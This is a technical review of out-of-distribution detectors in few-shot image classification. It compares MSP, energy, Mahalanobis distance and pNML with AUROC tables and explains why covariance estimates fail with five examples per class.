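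The main experiments build the classifier with a hypernetwork, a network that outputs the weights of another network. It has two layers of 256 units and takes the feature vector of one support image and outputs a vector of classifier weights. Averaging these vectors over the K examples of class n gives wₙ, and the logit for that class is wₙ · f(x) plus a bias. This is close to a prototype classifier, with a learned transformation applied before the average. Meta-training ran for up to 40,000 episodes.

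MSP, entropy, ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and pNML all score the same trained model, so they share its classification accuracy and differ only in how they rank the queries. The other two detectors, outlier exposure and the out-of-episode classifier (OEC), change the meta-training itself by including images from classes outside the episode as examples of unknowns. Mehta and colleagues also tested some of the detectors with an ordinary prototypical network on CIFAR-FS. The AUROC figures, in percent, are:

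| Detector | Hypernetwork, CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | Same, 10-shot | Hypernetwork, MiniImageNet, 5-shot | Same, 10-shot | Prototypes, CIFAR-FS, 5-shot | Same, 10-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 78.38 | 81.42 | 72.70 | 75.24 | 75.42 | 75.55 |
| ODIN | 78.73 | 81.83 | 72.86 | 75.45 | 75.31 | 75.39 |
| Entropy | 69.67 | 71.92 | 62.73 | 71.92 | – | – |
| Mahalanobis distance | 63.67 | 67.48 | 61.00 | 63.58 | 66.24 | 68.03 |
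| pNML | 60.41 | 66.43 | 56.32 | 62.11 | – | – |
| OEC | 79.11 | 82.06 | 72.81 | 75.01 | 74.32 | 74.40 |
| Outlier exposure | 81.68 | 83.14 | 73.81 | 74.84 | 73.13 | 74.14 |

Even the better detectors aren't good in absolute terms. With five examples per class and a threshold that accepts 90% of known inputs, maximum softmax probability accepts 58% of the unknown ones on CIFAR-FS and 70% on MiniImageNet. Mahalanobis distance accepts 80% and 84%.

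### How far the headline claim holds

With the hypernetwork, Mahalanobis distance and pNML trail MSP by 12 to 18 points, far more than any plausible sampling error. With prototypes, Mahalanobis distance trails by 8 to 9 points, a smaller but still large gap.

ODIN performs about as well as MSP because, with the settings chosen in tuning, it is MSP applied to an almost identical image. Mehta and colleagues tried temperatures (T) of 0.1, 1 and 10 and pixel changes (ε) of 0.2, 0.02 and 0.002. With five examples per class, T = 1 and ε = 0.002 worked best on the validation classes of both datasets. A temperature of 1 leaves the softmax unchanged, and if pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.002 is about half of one of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. ODIN scores slightly higher than MSP in all four hypernetwork columns and in all eight of their tests with wrong labels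 in the support set, but never by more than half a point. With prototypes, it scores slightly lower.

Outlier exposure is the exception to the claim that established detectors did not beat MSP. With the hypernetwork on CIFAR-FS, it beats MSP by 3.3 points with five examples per class and by 1.7 with ten. On MiniImageNet, it leads by 1.1 points with five examples and trails by 0.4 with ten. With prototypes, it trails MSP in both comparisons, by 2.3 and 1.4 points. OEC follows the same pattern, with smaller differences. In these episodes, no detector applied to an already trained model beat MSP by a meaningful margin, and training with unknowns helped with only one of the two classifiers.

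The choice of classifier mattered about as much as the choice among the better detection scores. On CIFAR-FS with five examples per class and MSP as the score, the hypernetwork's AUROC was 3 points higher than prototypes' and 6 points higher than fine-tuning's. Fine-tuning here means retraining a classifier on the support set. The order was reversed for classification accuracy, with fine-tuning at 80.4%, prototypes at 80.1% and the hypernetwork at 78.9%.

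This is a small exception to a well-known argument in *Open-Set Recognition*, which found that improving a classifier's accuracy on known classes raised the AUROC of plain MSP until it matched or beat specialised methods. *A Baseline Study and Benchmark for Few-Shot Open-Set Action Recognition* reports support for that argument in few-shot video. For one model, the correlation between accuracy and rejection performance was at least 0.97 across five datasets. But much of that correlation may arise because some datasets are easier than others for both tasks. On a single dataset of two-person interactions, STRM classified 95% of the known clips correctly and SAFSAR 92%, but STRM's AUROC was 75% and SAFSAR's was 91%. The two models used different scores, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy either.

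### Something is wrong with the entropy row

In the ten-shot columns, entropy has the same AUROC (71.92%, with the same ± value) and the same FPR@90 (69.02%) on both datasets. This is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so someone probably copied one pair of results into the wrong place.

The MiniImageNet figures are more likely to be wrong. Going from five to ten examples per class raises MSP by 2 to 3 points on both datasets and entropy by about 2 points on CIFAR-FS, but it raises entropy by 9 points on MiniImageNet. The tests with wrong labels also suggest an error there. With 10% of the labels wrong, MSP reaches 79.9% on CIFAR-FS, which is better than its five-shot result with clean labels, so these tests almost certainly used ten examples per class. In the same test, entropy's AUROC on MiniImageNet is 63.0%. If its ten-shot result with clean labels really were 71.9%, a few wrong labels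 would have lowered it by 9 points, compared with only 0.3 on CIFAR-FS. The true figure is probably in the mid-60s.

The five-shot gap between entropy and MSP, 9 points on CIFAR-FS and 10 on MiniImageNet, is also hard to explain from the formulas, because the two scores usually agree on which of two inputs is more certain. For example, if one input has a top probability of 90% and the rest is spread evenly over four other classes, an input with a lower top probability can have lower entropy only if its top probability is above 82.5%.

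Other papers report mixed results for entropy. *A Systematic Comparison of Training Objectives for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Image Classification* (Genç, Özdemir and Akbaş, 2026) used validation data to choose between MSP and entropy for standard classifiers, and entropy did better on all three datasets, but those classifiers had plentiful data. *Glocal Energy-based Learning for Few-Shot Open-Set Recognition* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) scored two ordinary few-shot classifiers by entropy. With five examples per class on MiniImageNet, the AUROC was 60% for a prototypical network, the same figure that Yu and colleagues list, and 63% for FEAT, a classifier that adjusts the prototypes to one another. Both are close to Mehta and colleagues' entropy result. Yet FEAT reached 83% on CIFAR-FS, where its classification accuracy was nearly the same. Entropy may do poorly in some episodes,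 but the row in Mehta and colleagues' table is weak evidence that it does.

### Scores that were missing from the test

The established detectors in the comparison date from 2017 to 2021, and the two that lost most heavily both depend on estimates from the support features. Several popular scores need no such estimate and do use the overall size of the logits. The simplest is the maximum logit, maxₙ zₙ. The energy score is similar:

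s(x) = log Σₙ exp(zₙ).

(Energy is the negative of this score, so low energy means "known".) For the two queries above, the maximum logits are −10 and −60, and the energy scores are −9.97 and −59.97. Both scores rank the distant query far below the near one, while MSP is the same for both. *Open-Set Recognition* recommends the maximum logit because the softmax removes much of the information about magnitude.

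Few episodic results exist for these scores. The video benchmark compared the maximum logit with MSP in one-shot episodes of fine-grained actions, such as handling objects in a particular way, and the maximum logit did consistently better. That comparison covers one model on one dataset. For the other model, which is based on distances, the benchmark kept MSP on the ground that the maximum logit needs bounded logits, which such a model doesn't produce. But a bound is useful only for the benchmark's accuracy measure, which uses a fixed threshold of 0.5. AUROC depends only on the ranking, so it would have been easy to compare the two scores on the distance-based model too, and that comparison is the most relevant to prototype classifiers.

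Wang and colleagues tested energy in episodes on MiniImageNet, tieredImageNet and CIFAR-FS, but they added a loss that trains the model to give unknown inputs high energy. In one-shot episodes, adding this loss raised AUROC from 69.9% to 72.0% on MiniImageNet and from 71.7% to 73.6% on tieredImageNet. These gains measure the benefit of the loss, so we can't infer from them whether energy would beat MSP on a model trained only to classify.

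Activation shaping, or ASH, is a later method that removes a large share of a network's weaker activations before computing the logits. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports that even its simplest version, which deletes the lowest 60% of activations, outperforms MSP, ODIN and energy on standard ImageNet tests. Energy already beat MSP on those tests, with an average AUROC of 86% compared with 82%. Mehta and colleagues, Wang and colleagues and the video benchmark all leave out ASH, so the claim that recent detectors fail with scarce data remains untested for some of the most successful ones.

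### MSP is also hard to beat with plentiful data

The standard ImageNet tests take their OOD images from other datasets, so those images differ from the training data in more than class, and may have a different style, framing or source. *ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) introduces a test that removes most of these differences. The known classes are the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1k, with roughly 1,300 training images each. The unknown images come from ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which those classes were drawn. The researchers removed classes that overlap with the known ones, spent 20 hours choosing among the rest by hand, and kept 31,807 images of 637 classes. They also excluded all living things, because the category tree classifies them inconsistently.

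They then averaged the AUROC of nine detectors over 13 convolutional networks. These are the results for seven of them, next to results on OpenImage-O, whose unknown images come from a different collection:

| Detector | ImageNet-OOD | OpenImage-O |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 79.8 | 84.6 |
| Maximum logit | 80.5 | 87.9 |
| Energy | 79.9 | 87.6 |
| Maximum cosine (between features and class weights) | 80.7 | 85.8 |
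| ASH | 79.5 | 90.1 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 64.8 | 76.0 |
| Nearest neighbours (distance to training images) | 59.3 | 76.0 |

ASH scores 5.5 points higher than MSP on OpenImage-O but slightly lower on ImageNet-OOD, where the best of the nine detectors beats MSP by only 0.9 points. Mahalanobis distance scores 15 points below MSP, about the same gap as in the five-shot episodes, even though it has hundreds of times more images per class here.

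Yang and colleagues conclude that newer detectors respond more to changes in how an image looks than to a change of class. In one example, a network recognised an ostrich with almost 100% confidence, and zooming in reduced that only to 98%. MSP still ranked the zoomed ostrich above 95% of the unknown images. Energy ranked it above 84%, and two newer scores ranked it above only 61% or 62%. The ecologist will probably see something similar with a badger in fog. A score that uses the overall distance to the prototypes could reject more boars, but it could also reject more badgers photographed in unusual conditions.

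The kind of unknown could also explain why Mahalanobis distance did poorly in Mehta and colleagues' tests. They contrast this result with the method's large gains over MSP when data is plentiful, and blame the small support set. But those published gains typically come from tests with OOD images from other datasets, while the unknowns in the episodes come from the same dataset as the known classes.

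Results vary more in other recent studies with plentiful data. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compares 22 scores on four datasets of small images. For convolutional networks trained from scratch, energy and the maximum logit lead most consistently on near-OOD inputs, and scores based on the geometry of the features do better as the inputs become more distant. For vision transformers fine-tuned from pretrained weights, no family of scores dominates on near-OOD inputs. The paper also cites *One Model, Many Behaviors* as finding that no detector is best for every way of training a ResNet-50. *Open Horizons* (2025) finds that energy is the most consistent score across three pretrained networks and that Mahalanobis distance does poorly on the two convolutional ones.

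The success of energy and the maximum logit in Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier's study is hard to reconcile with part of Yang and colleagues' explanation. On ImageNet-OOD, the maximum logit gained its 0.7 points by giving higher scores to known images that the network had misclassified, and it was no better at ranking the unknown images low. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier exclude misclassified known images from their OOD comparison, so energy and the maximum logit can't have gained this way in their study. The results most likely disagree because Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take their unknown images from other datasets, where a difference in appearance can help detection. Their near group consists of the datasets closest to the training data as measured by CLIP, which is a looser standard than requiring unseen classes from the same collection.

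In both studies, MSP and similar scores are strong at the related task of detecting known inputs that the classifier will get wrong. When Yang and colleagues counted misclassified images as failures along with the unknown ones, MSP scored 2.8 points higher than the maximum logit on their dataset. This is an advantage in few-shot use, where errors are common. With five examples per class, Mehta and colleagues' hypernetwork mislabels 28% of the known MiniImageNet queries. An ecologist who would rather check a photograph by hand than record the wrong species has a reason to prefer MSP, even if another score rejects slightly more boars.

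### How much of the result comes from scarcity

In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that the underlying problem is using a classifier at all, because its uncertainty concerns only which known label fits best and its training rewards only features that separate the known classes. They trained a network on the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10, then used dogs as the unknown class. Even with 5,000 training images per class, Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 54%, barely above chance, apparently because the features that distinguish cats from trucks did little to distinguish cats from dogs.

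A few-shot model may have an advantage here because its feature extractor was trained on 64 base classes, and separating those probably requires a wider range of features than separating three. More labelled images of the known classes wouldn't add features that the network doesn't need to separate those classes.

Having few examples probably still worsens detection, even with MSP. Genç and colleagues report near-OOD AUROCs of 88% on CIFAR-10 and 81% on CIFAR-100 for standard classifiers trained on all the data and scored by entropy. The CIFAR-100 figure is no better than MSP's ten-shot result on CIFAR-FS, but that classifier handles 100 known classes instead of five. CIFAR-10, with ten classes, is the closer comparison, and its AUROC is about 7 points higher than the ten-shot result and 10 points higher than the five-shot one. The unknown images also differ, so these gaps are only a rough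 guide.

The evidence that scarce data hurts performance is stronger for pNML. It comes last or second to last in Mehta and colleagues' hypernetwork tests, but Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier find it among the leading scores for vision transformers on some datasets when data is plentiful. Its deficit against MSP also shrinks when the support set grows from five to ten examples per class, from 18.0 to 15.0 points on CIFAR-FS and from 16.4 to 13.1 on MiniImageNet. The deficit of Mahalanobis distance barely changes, falling from 14.7 to 13.9 points on CIFAR-FS and staying at 11.7 on MiniImageNet.

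Ten examples are still very few, so these trends are inconclusive. Each test class has 600 images, enough to run the same episodes with 50, 100 or 500 labelled examples per class. With the network and the unknown classes unchanged, any change in the ranking of the detectors would come from the number of examples alone.

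## Why estimates of spread break down with five examples per class

Mahalanobis distance and pNML, the two detectors that did worst relative to maximum softmax probability (MSP) in Mehta and colleagues' five-shot episodes, both depend on how the support features are spread. In most directions, 25 photographs contain no information about spread, so the score depends on how the software handles those directions. Several methods can repair the estimate, and the simplest work well on text. It is less clear whether they would fix Mahalanobis distance on near-OOD images, where it can fail even with plentiful data.

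### How the Mahalanobis detector works

Plain distance to a prototype treats every direction in feature space alike. Suppose badger photographs vary a lot along a direction that reflects lighting and very little along one that reflects the stripes on the face. An offset of 3 in the lighting direction is unremarkable, but the same offset in the stripe direction is strong evidence that the animal isn't a badger. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this by dividing each squared offset by the variance in its direction.

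Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, built an OOD detector on this distance. Its core has four steps:

1. Average the features of each class n to get the class mean cₙ, which is the same thing as a prototype.
2. Subtract from each example's features the mean of its own class, and pool these deviations into one covariance matrix: V = (1/M) · Σ (f(x) − c)(f(x) − c)ᵀ, where M is the number of examples and c is the mean of x's class.
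3. Invert V.
4. Score a query by its distance to the closest class: s(x) = −minₙ (f(x) − cₙ)ᵀ V⁻¹ (f(x) − cₙ).

If the axes follow the main directions of spread, the distance in step 4 is the sum of ℓ²/λ over all directions, where ℓ is the query's offset along a direction and λ is the variance along it. Unlike MSP, this score gets worse when a query moves away from all the prototypes at once. Pooling assumes that every class has the same shape, but it lets us estimate a single covariance matrix from all the examples.

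With plentiful data this can work very well. For a CIFAR-10 classifier tested with house numbers as the unknown images, Lee and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.9%, compared with 89.9% for MSP. Adding a small pixel change like ODIN's and combining scores from several layers raised the AUROC to 99.1%.

### Twenty directions out of 640

The ecologist has five photographs of each of five animals. The five badger deviations are measured from the badgers' own mean, so they sum to zero and the fifth follows from the other four. Each class therefore contributes at most four independent directions, for a total of at most 20. With ten photographs per class, the limit is 45. Mehta and colleagues' feature extractor outputs 640 numbers, so V has zero variance in at least 620 directions with five photographs per class and 595 with ten, and even one such direction means that V has no inverse.

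The ecologist would need 129 photographs of each animal, 645 in total, before V could have an inverse. Even then the inverse would be poor, because 645 photographs are too few to estimate the 205,120 variances and covariances in V well. With one photograph per class, every deviation from the class mean is zero, so V is zero too.

Using an earlier layer doesn't avoid the problem. The four blocks of the network have 64, 160, 320 and 640 channels. If we average each channel over the image, as Lee and colleagues do, even the smallest block gives 64 features, more than the 45 directions available with ten examples.

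Suppose a class has two support examples, at (0, 0, 0) and (2, 0, 0), so its mean is (1, 0, 0). The sample variance, which divides by one less than the number of examples, is 2 along the first axis and zero along the other two.

One option is to use a pseudo-inverse, which inverts the nonzero variances and gives the remaining directions no weight. An offset of 3 on the first axis then adds 3²/2 = 4.5 to the distance, while an offset of any size on the other two axes adds nothing. A boar that differs from the badgers only along those two axes would therefore get a distance of zero, the best possible score.

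Another way is to add a small constant to every diagonal entry of the covariance matrix. With a constant of 0.01, an offset of 1 on an unseen axis adds 1/0.01 = 100, while an offset of 3 on the first axis adds about 4.5. The detector would then reject a new badger for a modest difference in a direction where it has no data. With a constant of 1, the same offsets add 1 and 3, so the offset on the first axis counts more. The two support examples provide no basis for choosing between these constants.

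A new badger photograph will differ from the badger prototype in the unseen directions of the 640-dimensional space too, and so will a photograph of a boar. If the constant is tiny, those directions account for almost the whole score. The detector then measures something close to plain distance, except that it ignores the 20 directions in which the support set showed some spread.

### What Mehta and colleagues' evidence shows

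Mehta and colleagues suggest that Mahalanobis distance and pNML did so badly because of this degenerate matrix. As evidence, they plot the singular values of the covariance matrix, which are the variances in its main directions, with few and with many examples per class. The few-shot matrix is degenerate, as it must be, given the count above. The plot doesn't show how much of the drop in AUROC is due to this degeneracy.

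Lee and colleagues score a query at several layers and learn a weight for each layer from validation data. When Mehta and colleagues tried this, the weights overfitted the few support examples and the OOD examples used for validation. They got better results by using the highest score from any layer.

Taking the maximum score across layers could also cause problems. Mehta and colleagues score each layer by the logarithm of a Gaussian density, and these scores aren't on a common scale when one layer has 64 features and another has 640. The same layer might supply the maximum for nearly every query. If different layers do supply it, a query passes if it looks typical at any one of them. Early layers respond mostly to edges and colours, which would make a boar look typical in a set of woodland photographs. This rule may therefore account for some of the Mahalanobis detector's 12-to-15-point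 deficit against MSP.

### pNML depends on a similar matrix

In *Single Layer Predictive Normalized Maximum Likelihood for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bibas, Feder and Hassner (2021) add the query to the training data under each class label in turn, refit the classifier's last layer each time, and record the probability that the refitted classifier gives to that label. If the training data already determine the label, these probabilities add up to about 1. If adding one example is enough to make any of several labels look likely, they add up to more. The logarithm of the sum is called the regret, and a query with high regret is classified as unknown.

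No refitting is necessary in practice, because Bibas and colleagues derive a formula:

Γ = log Σᵢ pᵢ / (pᵢ + pᵢᵃ(1 − pᵢ)).

Here pᵢ is the original probability of class i, and a is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how far one added example could change the prediction for this query. It is near 0 when the query lies in directions where the training features vary a lot. When a is 0, the fractions add up to 1 and the regret is 0. If any part of the query's feature vector lies outside the directions that the training features cover, a is exactly 1.

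With plentiful data, a is informative. On a CIFAR-100 classifier with house numbers as the unknowns, pNML reached an AUROC of 96.2%, compared with 82.6% for MSP. But 25 support vectors span at most 25 of the 640 feature dimensions. (The limit is 25 here because pNML doesn't subtract the class means.) Practically every query therefore has a component outside that span, which makes a = 1 for both badgers and boars, and the regret then depends only on the classifier's probabilities.

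Worse, setting a = 1 would make the most confident predictions look the most unknown. The formula becomes Γ = log Σᵢ 1/(2 − pᵢ). (The paper prints pᵢ² in place of pᵢ in this limit, which doesn't follow from its own formula.) With five classes, the regret is log 3 = 1.10 when one class has all the probability, and log 2.78 = 1.02 when all five have equal shares.

Bibas and colleagues' recipe for deep networks uses a pseudo-inverse of the training features, which works when those features span the whole space. With 25 examples, it drops any part of the query outside their span. The recipe also scales every feature vector to length 1, so a boar whose vector lies mostly outside the span has little left inside it. The boar then gets a small value of a, and therefore a low regret, because it is unlike the support set. Mehta and colleagues' pNML scored above 50%, so they probably didn't compute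 it this way.

### Estimating fewer numbers

Twenty-five photographs give a tolerable estimate of each feature's own variance, though they can't determine all 205,120 numbers in V. If the features follow bell curves, this estimate has a standard error of about 32%, or 21% with ten photographs per class. A simple fix is therefore to keep the diagonal of V and set everything else to zero. For example, if two support examples lie at (0, 0, 0) and (2, 2, 2), the full matrix covers only one direction, so it has no inverse. The diagonal matrix does have an inverse, because each of the three features has a variance of 2. Liu and colleagues' PEELER learns such a diagonal scaling during meta-training.

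Shrinkage keeps some of the off-diagonal information by mixing V with a matrix that has the same variance in every direction:

V′ = (1 − α)V + α · v̄ · I,

where v̄ is the average variance per feature, I is the identity matrix and α is between 0 and 1. The Ledoit–Wolf method calculates the α that should minimise the expected squared error in the matrix.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, tested these repairs on chatbot utterances. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 768 features, on five utterances per intent, and repeated each experiment 20 times with new samples. Their plain version uses the pseudo-inverse, and the shrinkage version uses α = 0.1. The AUROC figures, in percent, are:

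| Dataset | Support examples in total | Plain Mahalanobis | Diagonal | Shrinkage | MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, grouped into 3 broad intents | 15 | 71.4 | 94.8 | 94.9 | 93.0 |
| SNIPS, 5 intents | 25 | 76.6 | 90.5 | 90.2 | 89.3 |
| ROSTD, original intents | 60 | 85.1 | 93.9 | 94.4 | 92.1 |
| CLINC150, 150 intents | 750 | 94.3 | 94.4 | 94.8 | 94.1 |

Shrinkage gains 24 points with 15 examples but only half a point with 750, which is about the number of features. It makes no difference with the 1,500 examples that CLINC150 provides at ten utterances per intent. Ledoit–Wolf came within 0.1 points of the fixed α in every five-shot test, so the exact amount of shrinkage doesn't seem to matter much.

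SNIPS is the closest match to the ecologist's problem. It has five known classes with five examples each, and the unknown utterances are near-OOD because they come from the dataset's two other intents. Plain Mahalanobis distance scores 12.6 points below MSP, a deficit similar to the one in the image episodes. Both repairs raise it to about 1 point above MSP, but results vary by 3 to 4 points between repeats, so the repaired detector is competitive with MSP but not clearly better.

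It isn't clear how much of this success comes from the estimated spread. With 25 examples and 768 features, the support set covers at most 24 directions. At α = 0.1, an offset in one of the other directions counts nearly 300 times as much as the same offset in a typical covered direction. The repaired score is therefore close to a plain distance that ignores a few directions. Talur and colleagues don't include plain distance in their comparison, so we can't tell whether it would have done as well.

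### Borrowing the spread from other classes

Simple CNAPS, a few-shot classifier from Bateni, Goyal and colleagues (2019), in *Improved Few-Shot Visual Classification*, estimates a separate matrix for each class and fills the gaps from the rest of the task:

Qₙ = λVₙ + (1 − λ)V_task + βI, with λ = K/(K + 1).

Vₙ comes from the K examples of class n, and V_task comes from all the support examples regardless of class. With five examples per class, Vₙ gets five sixths of the weight, and this share grows with K. The βI term guarantees that the estimate can be inverted.

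Simple CNAPS, which classifies by Mahalanobis distance, averaged 72.2% accuracy over 13 datasets, compared with 69.6% for the same system with squared Euclidean distance. Bateni and colleagues were surprised that Mahalanobis distance worked with as few as four examples per class. One likely reason is that they trained the system with this distance, so it could learn features whose spread is easier to estimate. Mehta and colleagues instead applied Mahalanobis distance to a network trained for a different classifier.

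Better classification is only weak evidence of better rejection, though. If all classes share one matrix V, the distance to every class contains the same term f(x)ᵀV⁻¹f(x), which cancels when a classifier compares distances, just as ‖f(x)‖² does for prototypes. A detector uses the distance itself, so errors in V⁻¹ affect its score through that term. Simple CNAPS has a different matrix for each class, so the term cancels only partly, but Bateni and colleagues measured only classification accuracy.

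The spread could also be estimated from the base classes. The base classes of CIFAR-FS or MiniImageNet provide 38,400 images, which is plenty for estimating a covariance matrix over 640 features. This assumes that badgers vary in roughly the same directions as the animals and objects in the base classes.

Lee and colleagues used a similar method to add classes to an existing classifier without retraining the network. They computed a mean for each new class and averaged the covariances of all classes so far with equal weight. When they started with half the classes of CIFAR-100 and added the other half, the method scored 40.0% on a measure that balances accuracy on old and new classes, compared with 32.9% for plain distance. When they started with all of CIFAR-100 and added 100 ImageNet classes, the scores were 22.1% and 17.1%. Borrowed spread therefore seems to transfer to new classes to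 some extent, but this is also a classification result, and the experiment didn't limit the new classes to a handful of examples.

### Near unknowns are a problem even with plentiful data

Mahalanobis distance can fail even if we know the spread exactly. Suppose known images vary by one standard deviation in each of 640 independent directions, and unknown images do the same but are shifted by five standard deviations in one direction. A detector using only that direction would have an AUROC above 99.9%. Mahalanobis distance combines the squared deviations in all 640 directions. Known images have an average squared distance of 640 with a standard deviation of 36, and the shift adds only 25 to that average, so AUROC is about 69%. Near-OOD images are likely to resemble this case, since they differ from known images in relatively few respects.

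In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) found that, for a network trained on all of CIFAR-100, unknown images from CIFAR-10 were further away on average than known images in the 120 directions with the largest variance. In the remaining directions, which made up much of the total distance, the two groups were about equally far away. Even with 500 training images per class, Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, compared with 80.1% for MSP.

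Relative Mahalanobis distance takes the distance to each class and subtracts the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all the training data without labels. Directions that don't help to separate the classes contribute about equally to both distances and mostly cancel. This raised AUROC to 81.0%, slightly above MSP. On a set of bacterial gene sequences, it raised AUROC from 53.1% to 69.0%, compared with 66.5% for MSP. But the method requires a second covariance matrix, and one fitted to 25 support images captures variation in at most 24 directions, so in the few-shot setting it still needs shrinkage or borrowed data.

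The plain detector can also work well on near unknowns. Using a large pretrained vision transformer, Ren and colleagues measured an AUROC of 67.2% on the same CIFAR test before fine-tuning. After they fine-tuned the network on CIFAR-100, the AUROC was 94.4%, about 2 points above MSP. They suggest that fine-tuning removes features that don't help to separate the known classes. The feature extractor in a few-shot episode isn't fine-tuned on its five classes, so many of its 640 features probably reflect differences that matter only for other classes. Fine-tuning could also help explain why the repairs worked for Talur and colleagues, who fine-tuned their network on the known intents.

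The more recent *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) keeps the covariance formula but scales every feature vector to length 1 before computing the means and the covariance. Without scaling, the vectors' lengths vary much more, both within and between classes, than the Gaussian assumption allows. In one network where Mahalanobis distance did badly, images with short feature vectors were scored as in-distribution whether or not they were, and scaling largely fixed this. Over 44 ImageNet models, it reduced the average share of OOD images accepted at 95% ID acceptance from 42.5% to 34.9%, compared with 52.7% for MSP.

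Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier take this as a sign that the earlier failures on ImageNet came from unsuitable features, not a flaw in the principle. Scaling takes almost no compute and needs no extra examples, so it is worth trying in a few-shot system. But it doesn't make V invertible, since 25 scaled vectors still give only 20 independent deviations, whereas Müller and Hein estimated their ImageNet matrices from more than a million images.

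### Separating scarce data from near unknowns

Every episode in Mehta and colleagues' experiments combines few examples with unknowns that are similar to the known classes, so either or both could have caused the failure. One way to test the effect of having few examples is to repeat an ordinary experiment with less data, as *No True State-of-the-Art?* (Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) did on 16 pairs of known and unknown image datasets. Mahalanobis distance beat MSP on 14 pairs with all the training data, but on only 7 with a tenth of it.

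Tajwar and colleagues blame the poor result on the covariance estimate. A singular covariance matrix can't be the reason, because a tenth of CIFAR-10 is 5,000 images and their ResNet-34 has only 512 features. They also trained the network on the smaller set, so the features changed along with the matrix. Lee and colleagues had earlier reduced the CIFAR-10 training set in a similar way and found that their detector held up better than MSP, the opposite result.

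In a cleaner experiment on the original ROSTD intents, Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa on five utterances per intent, then varied only the number of utterances used to estimate the covariance matrix. AUROC rose from 85.0% with 60 utterances to 98.9% with about 30,000, close to the 99.8% reported for a model trained on the full dataset. Most of the improvement came within the first 400 utterances. At least for these text data, five examples per class were enough to produce good features, and the poor estimate of spread caused nearly all the loss in AUROC.

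On SNIPS, going from five to ten examples per class cut the plain detector's deficit against MSP from 12.6 points to 4.0, but it barely reduced the deficit in Mehta and colleagues' image episodes, which also have five classes. This suggests that scarcity isn't the only problem in the image episodes. The untuned features, the near unknowns and the rule for combining layers are all plausible reasons why the extra examples helped so little.

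A better test would change only V, keeping Mehta and colleagues' trained network, the five-shot prototypes and the queries the same and scoring only the final layer. Researchers could estimate V first from the 25 support images and then from the nearly 3,000 other images of the same five classes, leaving out the queries. They could test both versions on the other 15 test classes and on a different dataset, such as house numbers. If the main cause is having too few images, the larger sample should close most of the gap to MSP on the other 15 classes. If the main cause is that those classes are too similar to the five known ones, the gap should remain, but the detector should do well on house numbers.

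Nobody seems to have published this experiment for images. The text results suggest that a well-estimated V would remove much of the deficit. But Ren and colleagues' detector trailed MSP by 5 points on CIFAR-100 even with all the training data, so some of the deficit would probably remain. A third version of V, estimated from the base classes, would also be worth testing, since it is the one the ecologist could use.

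## What a handful of examples leaves undetermined: the class centre, its extent and the threshold

Even if the ecologist could get each class's covariance from another source, five photographs of badgers would still leave uncertain where the centre of the class is, how far the class extends, and which cut-off separates an odd-looking badger from another animal. More photographs improve the estimate of the centre quickly and the cut-off more slowly, but they determine the extent only if the detector also includes some assumption about what counts as a class.

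### The error in a prototype

In the simplest model of a class, each of d features varies independently around the class's true mean with variance σ². A prototype averages K examples, so its own error has variance σ²/K in each direction. A new member of the class deviates from the true mean with variance σ². The two deviations are independent, so their variances add up, and the expected squared distance between the new member and the prototype is

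dσ²(1 + 1/K).

With 640 features, as in Mehta and colleagues' network, this is 640σ² if the centre is known exactly, 768σ² if it is estimated from five examples and 1,280σ² if it is estimated from one.

If an outlier class has the same spread and its mean is at a squared distance of 100σ² from the known class's mean, its members' squared distances from the prototype are on average 100σ² larger than those of known inputs, whatever K is. But the squared distances of known inputs have a standard deviation of √(2d) · σ²(1 + 1/K), which is larger when K is small. The gap between the two classes is therefore 2.8 standard deviations with an exact mean, 2.3 with five examples and 1.4 with one. These gaps correspond to AUROCs of roughly 97%, 94% and 86%. The figures are only illustrative, since real features are neither independent nor equally variable, but they suggest that with five examples, the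 error in the centre is a fairly small part of the problem.

Extra examples help classification more than detection. In the same model, if the squared distance between the means of two known classes is 100σ², accuracy rises from 86% with one example per class to over 99% with five. Much of a query's deviation from its class mean cancels when a classifier compares distances, but it remains in the single distance that a detector uses.

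Roth and Wagle (2020), in *One of These (Few) Things Is Not Like the Others*, found a similar pattern on MSCOCO, a collection of cluttered photographs. Each episode had three known classes, and a quarter of the queries were "junk" from other classes. Going from one example per class to five raised their best network's accuracy on known queries from 63% to 73% and its AUROC from 69% to 77%, but it still detected only 39% of the junk. Accuracy improved quickly up to about five examples and slowly after that, and a simulation with Gaussian classes showed much the same trend. The best network with five examples was as accurate as a smaller one with 15, so a better network helped about as much as more labels. Both had trained on ImageNet, which includes many of the same objects.

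The factor 1 + 1/K also appears in a lower bound that Cao, Law and Fidler (2019) derive for the accuracy of prototype classifiers in *A Theoretical Analysis of the Number of Shots in Few-Shot Learning*. It multiplies the scatter within classes, so scatter does the most harm when K is small. They trained one of their networks on MiniImageNet episodes with the same number of examples per class as the test, and it reached 53% accuracy with one example, 70% with five and 75% with ten. When they trained it with ten examples per class and tested it with one, it reached only 42%. They suggest that training with few examples puts more pressure on the network to reduce the scatter within classes.

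Base classes can reduce the error without new labels. After training, Cao and colleagues kept only the 60 directions of the feature space along which the means of the base classes differed most relative to the scatter within classes. For a network trained on five-example episodes, this raised accuracy from 47% to 52% with one example per class and left it unchanged at 70% with five. They tested only classification, though. In a detector, the discarded directions might include the one that separates boars from badgers, even if it did little to separate the base classes.

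### Pug or dog?

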